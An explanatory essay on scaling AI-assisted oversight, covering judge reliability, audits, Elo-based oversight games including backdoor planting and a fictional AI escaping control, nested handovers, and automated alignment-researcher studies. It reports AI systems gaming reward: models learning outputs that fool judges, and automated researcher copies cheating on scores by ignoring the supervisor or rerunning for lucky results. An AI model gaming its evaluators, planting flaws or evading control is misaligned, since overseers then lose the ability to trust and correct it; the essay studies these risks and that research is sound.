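The usual reply to the circularity objection is to bring in evidence that doesn't share the judge's mistakes. Less capable models can provide some of it. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges correlated at only 0.07 with those of smaller open models. Adding five of these smaller models to the six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. Adding independent judges helps only if they are also good enough. Similarly, a critic that reasons differently still has to understand the work well enough to find its flaws.

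A developer could also keep a more capable AI judge out of training and use it to check the results, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest for tasks without known answers. But in a synthetic study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned adversarial outputs that also fooled a separate gold-standard judge and scored highly on a popular benchmark. A second AI judge's approval is therefore weak evidence unless the two judges are known to make different errors.

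Human audits are more independent than audits by another model, because people share fewer of a model's mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that their weaker AI judges gained little from debate, and they have doubts about fully automated training where the stakes are high. A small audit can find a common problem. If 5% of a model's outputs exploit the judge, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one such output. If the problem affects one output in a thousand, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. These figures assume that auditors recognise an exploit when they see one, so audits work best on tasks that people could have supervised themselves.

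Automatic checks avoid this limit where they exist. Developers could mix problems with known answers into training and track the judge's MCC on them, even if most of the other tasks have no answer key. If a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, a model that learns to exploit them on research proposals should also start exploiting them on mathematics, where the judge's MCC would visibly drop. This would not catch an exploit that works only on research proposals, or a model that behaves well only where the answers are known.

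## How far AI-assisted oversight can reach

Capability-bootstrapping methods have to work on every new generation of models. Most experiments with debate and critics test one weak judge on one stronger model, so they can't show whether the judge keeps up when both improve. If oversight improves more slowly than the systems it covers, a method that works today could fail after a few generations, even if no single round of training goes wrong.

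### Rating both sides

To measure this, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game in which the overseen model tries to get something past the overseer and the overseer tries to stop it. They had 14 language models play one another in both roles and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role.

Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has the rating E_G and the overseen model has the rating E_H, the overseer succeeds with probability

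p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer has a 50% chance of success. An overseer 400 points behind has about a 9% chance, and one 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance.

Engels and colleagues then looked at how these ratings change with general capability, which they measured by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat while the model is too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model can't play any better.

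They checked this on a simple game in which two players take turns to say between one and four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Once models had found this strategy, they gained nothing from extra capability. A program that checks formal proofs is already at this upper limit, so its checks don't get harder when the opponent is more capable.

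Between the flat parts, the side with the steeper slope gains an advantage as both sides improve. Suppose the two sides start level and each gains 400 points of general capability. If the overseer gains one point in the game for each general point and the overseen model gains half a point, the overseer ends up 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. After another 400 general points each, it wins 91% of the time. With the slopes swapped, the overseer's chances fall to 24% and then 9%.

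A fixed-strength supervisor's Elo rating stays the same as models become more capable, because unaided human judgement doesn't improve with them. If the overseen model's rating rises point for point with its general capability, the odds against the supervisor grow tenfold every 400 points. Amplification and recursive reward modelling are meant to make the supervisor's rating rise with model capability too. Debate can keep the same human judge, so it has to prevent the debaters from getting better at misleading that judge.

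### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues fitted these lines for four games. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 general points, using whatever number of intermediate overseers works best:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Overseen model's rating as capability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
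|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters has the right answer | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the one player secretly working against them | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw deliberately planted in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company's control | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

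The 51.7% for Debate reflects hardly any supervision, although it is far higher than the results for the other games. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas an overseer that acted at random in the other three games would almost never win.

The flat line for debaters shows that more capable debaters did not mislead the judge more often, presumably because each faced an equally capable opponent. But they did not help the judge either, or the line would have fallen. The ratings in the table come from 20 questions. Results were similar on two of three other sets of 20, and on the third the judge's rating was mostly flat as well.

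A favourable slope is also not enough if the overseer starts far behind, as the Wargames result shows. In Backdoor Code, the overseer starts ahead but loses its lead as models improve. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer both starts ahead and gains more from progress.

The slope in Backdoor Code mostly reflects programming skill. Weaker models often failed to produce a working flaw, which counted as a loss. Working flaws written by more capable models were no more likely to escape notice than those written by weaker ones. The overseen model's advantage might therefore stop growing when nearly every attempt works, although Engels and colleagues assume that it keeps growing.

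All four estimates also extend the lines beyond the data. The weakest model had an Arena rating of 1103 and the strongest 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. Even the strongest models won little more than half of their Backdoor Code games against the weakest overseers, so the estimate of 10% success for the overseer depends on the steep line continuing into a range where nobody had a model to test. A post about the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts the chance of success close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, though in the paper debate levels off near 50%.

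### One handover or several

Developers could cover a large capability gap in several steps. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one and, if that goes well, the stronger model could oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It is the same idea as the rounds of amplification, but with an explicit chance of failure at each handover.

Suppose both slopes are 1, and the overseer has an advantage of A points over an equally capable opponent. If the total gap is D points and developers divide it into n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

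p(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | No advantage | 300-point advantage | 1,000-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 3% | 38% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% | 97.8% |

In the middle column, the overseer has a 300-point advantage and the total gap is 400 points. With a single step, the overseer is 100 points behind and has a 36% chance of success. With two steps, each gap is 200 points, so the overseer is 100 points ahead each time and has a 64% chance. But it has to succeed twice, and the chance of that is 64% × 64%, or 41%. With four steps, each one succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time.

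Engels and colleagues prove that extra steps never help an overseer without an advantage, because it is behind at every step and each one adds another chance to fail. When the overseer has a very large advantage, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the gap in points, or roughly one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6, and their numerical search found that nine steps were best.

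Handovers matter more for larger gaps. With the same 300-point advantage, the chance of success across an 800-point gap is 5% in one step but 17% in four. Across a 1,200-point gap, it is 0.6% in one step and 7% in five or six. Even with the best number of steps, each additional 400 points of gap multiplies the chance of success by about 0.41. Handovers slow this decline but can't stop it while the two slopes are equal.

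Different slopes change this completely. Keep the initial advantage of 300 points and the overseen model's slope of 1, and let every handover cover 200 general points:

| Overseer's slope | All of 5 handovers succeed | All of 10 handovers succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | Almost never |
| 1 | 11% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 33% |

With the steepest slope, the overseer's lead grows at each handover. Nearly all the risk is in the first few handovers, and after ten the overall chance of success hardly falls any further. With the shallowest slope, the overseer starts ahead but soon falls behind. So whether bootstrapping can work over a very long range depends mostly on whether oversight gains more from capability than evasion does, because a large initial advantage extends the range only to a limited degree.

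Oversight that succeeds 33% of the time would still be useless for a system that could do great harm. Engels and colleagues compare their results with American safety standards of fewer than 1 fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation for nuclear reactors. Such figures would be hard to reach. Under their formula, with equal slopes and a gap of 400 points, an overseer would need an advantage of about 1,520 points to reduce the risk to one in a thousand. Such an overseer would lose to an equally capable opponent only about once in 6,300 games.

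Developers also face the risk again each time they repeat the whole process. If each repetition has a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of having avoided one drops to half after about 69 repetitions. Repeating the process half as often would then protect developers for about as long as halving the risk per repetition.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula multiplies the chances of success at each step, which assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, success at one step could make success at the next more or less likely. If four steps each had a 76% chance but always succeeded or failed together, the whole chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 33%. But an overseer that inherited a slight flaw from its predecessor may oversee less well than its capability suggests, as when a model that learned to fool its judge becomes the next judge. Engels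 and colleagues measured only single steps, so we can't tell from their data which effect is larger.

The calculation also gives a model full trust after one success. A judge who notices a planted flaw stops one attempt but doesn't make the model that planted it honest. Developers would still have to retrain the model and find out whether the training worked before letting it oversee anything. On the other hand, a more capable overseer may be better than its predecessor at finding the situations where the next model would misbehave. Developers could also notice a failure later and go back a step, whereas the calculation treats every failure as final.

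The games are simple, and the models were playing roles. Engels and colleagues told them to deceive or escape because they could not retrain the many proprietary models to do so. In Wargames, a third model described what happened and decided who had won. Being able to write a plausible escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. Arena ratings are also flawed because they partly measure how much people like an answer. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable.

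For these reasons, the success rates are poor forecasts. The method is more useful, because a developer could use it to measure both slopes for its own form of oversight, on tasks with known answers, and see early whether the overseer is falling behind.

### How far researchers want oversight to go

Leike's target of about four orders of magnitude of compute beyond human level falls short of superintelligence. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he guessed that reaching the target might take two or three levels of recursive reward modelling, and he placed superintelligence more than ten orders beyond human level. The supervised models would have to find methods for covering the remaining gap of at least six orders, or a factor of a million in compute.

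Leike accepted that these models might fail, because aligning superintelligence could be too difficult or even impossible. He argued that the plan should do at least as well as human researchers would, since by assumption the models are better at the relevant work and developers can run many more of them.

He also saw a reason four orders might not be enough. Models have uneven skills. GPT-4, for example, could beat anyone at a trivia quiz but was worse at arithmetic than most educated people. A model that outperforms human alignment researchers at every part of their job will probably be far beyond them at some parts. People would have to supervise those skills too, and developers cannot easily train a model that is strong only where they need it.

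Leike's suggestion for catching lies also fits a limited target. Developers can check whether a model's claims agree with its answers to related questions, with its criticism of its own work, with the laws of probability, and with what researchers find inside the network. Each check makes it harder to lie consistently. Developers would need enough checks that only a model more capable than their best one could lie and still pass them all. That seems more achievable than building a test that no liar could pass, though someone would still have to estimate how much capability a consistent lie requires.

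The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar target for a different reason. He is reasonably optimistic that research on debate and other AI assistance will help people oversee somewhat smarter systems, but doubts that debate or amplification will scale to arbitrarily powerful ones. He thinks researchers should aim at AI whose general capabilities are roughly human-level or somewhat superhuman, though it might still be very superhuman in narrower fields. In that range, better oversight could help developers control AI systems, get more safety research out of them, and perhaps prepare to rely on them completely.

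This target affects which experiments are worth doing. Greenblatt is most interested in three areas: making it hard for an AI to subvert its overseers, assuming it is trying to; improving work on subjects that are hard to check, such as philosophy and strategy; and detecting reward hacking that people would usually miss. Researchers can study all three without a theory of how to oversee a superintelligence.

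Greenblatt dislikes the name "scalable oversight" for methods that he doesn't expect to scale very far. Another researcher in the same online discussion prefers "recursive oversight", defined as techniques that try to bootstrap from weak to stronger oversight. That definition covers amplification and recursive reward modelling but not debate, so it is narrower than "capability-bootstrapping". The same researcher shares Greenblatt's doubts about recursive methods but thinks that debate-like methods could plausibly scale without limit, though existing ones would need substantial new ideas to do so.

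That researcher also sees promise in methods that draw on what the overseen model knows. If a model knows that its program contains a security flaw, and developers can reliably get it to reveal this, nobody else has to be able to find the flaw. The available knowledge would grow with the model, so the overseer would not need to catch up. Weak-to-strong generalisation is partly an attempt at this. The main difficulty, which Burns and colleagues raised, is that a model may learn to say what a person would say instead of what it knows.

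These positions differ less in practice than they appear to, because nobody in the discussion claims that an existing method can oversee an arbitrarily capable system. They disagree about whether to look for such a method now or to get reliable help from somewhat superhuman models first. Waiting makes sense only if those models can do alignment research and people can tell when they have done it well.

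### Setting AI researchers to work

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an early test in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem itself to work on. The copies had to find ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters using labels from one with half a billion. Each copy could propose methods, run experiments, share findings on a forum and submit predictions for scoring.

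Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 on a task of predicting which chat response people preferred. The nine copies of an AI model reached 0.97 after five days, for about $18,000.

The copies had some advantages. They worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. They could also submit as often as they liked and choose the method with the best score, which favours methods that happen to suit the test questions. Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that on new tasks the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, where it scored about twice the human result. Another leading method scored 0.75 in mathematics but worsened the programming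 results.

The gains disappeared when Wen and colleagues adapted one of the better methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's own training system. The result improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. (The method described in the technical report had scored 0.78, well below the best, although Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective.) Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too simple. They tried only one method, so others may still work, but there is no evidence yet that this research improves a production model.

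Some copies also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions prevented this kind of cheating only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic's larger plan would continue the bootstrapping. If AI researchers found weak-to-strong methods that work across many fields, developers could use them to train AI systems to judge aspects of research that can't be scored automatically, such as whether a project is well planned. But the copies could improve their methods only because someone had the correct labels. Developers would be using those methods where such labels are missing, which is the leap of faith that Leike had said he was not a fan of.

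### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Automated researchers have also worked directly on bad behaviour in other models. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) then covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, inventing facts and helping with harmful requests.

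For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. A method could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Its score depended on how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed on three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean so that a method could not score well while doing badly on one of them. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap gives an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%.

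According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a test the copies had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues let the copies optimise for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so the variety of tests seems to matter.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their proposals, while the best automated result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI systems find promising methods,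 and people refine them, rather than as a direct contest.

In the experiment most relevant to bootstrapping, a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet's best data set had only about 2,400 examples.

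This was a handover because a weaker system improved the behaviour of a stronger one without human labels for each example. However, the two models were close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet was also optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the 65% could overstate the improvement in other situations. And Sonnet could rely on an audit that people had already designed, whereas an overseer of much stronger models might not know what to test for.

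Side effects are another reason for caution. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it caused a statistically clear drop in general ability. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every drop was small enough to pass. They acknowledge that this check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extended further training on other tasks.

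Another copy of Opus 4.8 looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these, the AI researchers reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, and none of the 39 produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. That is encouraging, but the monitor was the same model as the researchers it watched, so it may share their blind spots. The researchers also made little effort to hide what they were doing, and often described it in their written reasoning.

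### Which research people can check

Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, calls the target of this work an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is an AI system that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that it can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and that it would help with the rest of the work. Overseeing it is also easier, because the overseers have to judge research at the level of top experts rather than research far beyond it.

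Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people can evaluate them:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear score | Reducing sycophancy, improving weak-to-strong generalisation |
| Ordinary empirical science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes proofs, along with judgement about what they mean | Finding out how a network produces its answers |
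| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Describing new threats, judging an overall safety plan |

Both Anthropic studies belong in the first row, and their tasks are close to Carlsmith's own examples. Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem because it has a single objective score, and that the result does not mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists. The studies are good evidence that AI can speed up research once someone has built a trustworthy test, but very little evidence about whether AI could build such a test or notice that an important one is missing.

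Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that the real question is when machines can propose their own research directions effectively. The two studies give mixed evidence on even a modest version of this question. Wen and colleagues found that giving each copy a different starting point helped a great deal, because otherwise the copies quickly settled on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting with experienced researchers' ideas, even when five copies each started with a different one. People had already chosen the problem and the score in both studies, so neither tested the more important decision of what to work on.

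Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical science, because people have a good record of judging it in fields like physics and biology, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate it. He worries more about conceptual research, where experts often disagree for a long time and no experiment settles the matter. His examples include the original proposals for amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. People could not test those ideas properly when they first appeared, so they had to decide by argument whether the ideas were worth years of work.

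When people judge a colleague's argument, they can usually assume that the colleague is trying to do good research and has not written the paper just to please them. They may have less reason to assume this about an AI system. Carlsmith therefore wants to evaluate how a system works and how its behaviour generalises, as well as the research it produces. Evaluating the system becomes more important as its research gets harder to judge, but it is less reliable if the system is deliberately misleading its evaluators.

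Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve the evaluation of everything else. Thousands of AI researchers could run experiments on debate, look for signs of deception inside networks, and test how well an overseer's judgement carries over to subjects without clear answers. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP would not require major conceptual advances beyond what people can make themselves. If it does require them, developers would need help with conceptual research before they had a system they could trust to provide it.

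People could stay involved at that point. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from a "hand-off", after which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. Before a hand-off, AI systems could continue their research while people review it and intervene when they find a problem. This keeps human review from slowing the research, as long as people find problems before later work depends on the flawed results. But Anthropic warns that the models' ideas may eventually become so hard to verify that they amount to an "alien science".

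Even without that problem, alignment research might progress more slowly than capabilities. Chen and colleagues expect the harder failures to appear only when AI agents work for days at a time. With 30-minute training runs, one AI researcher can make up to 96 attempts in 48 hours. If each attempt took three days to evaluate, it could finish two in a week. Developers could run more attempts in parallel, but they would still have to wait for the results of the last idea before testing the next.
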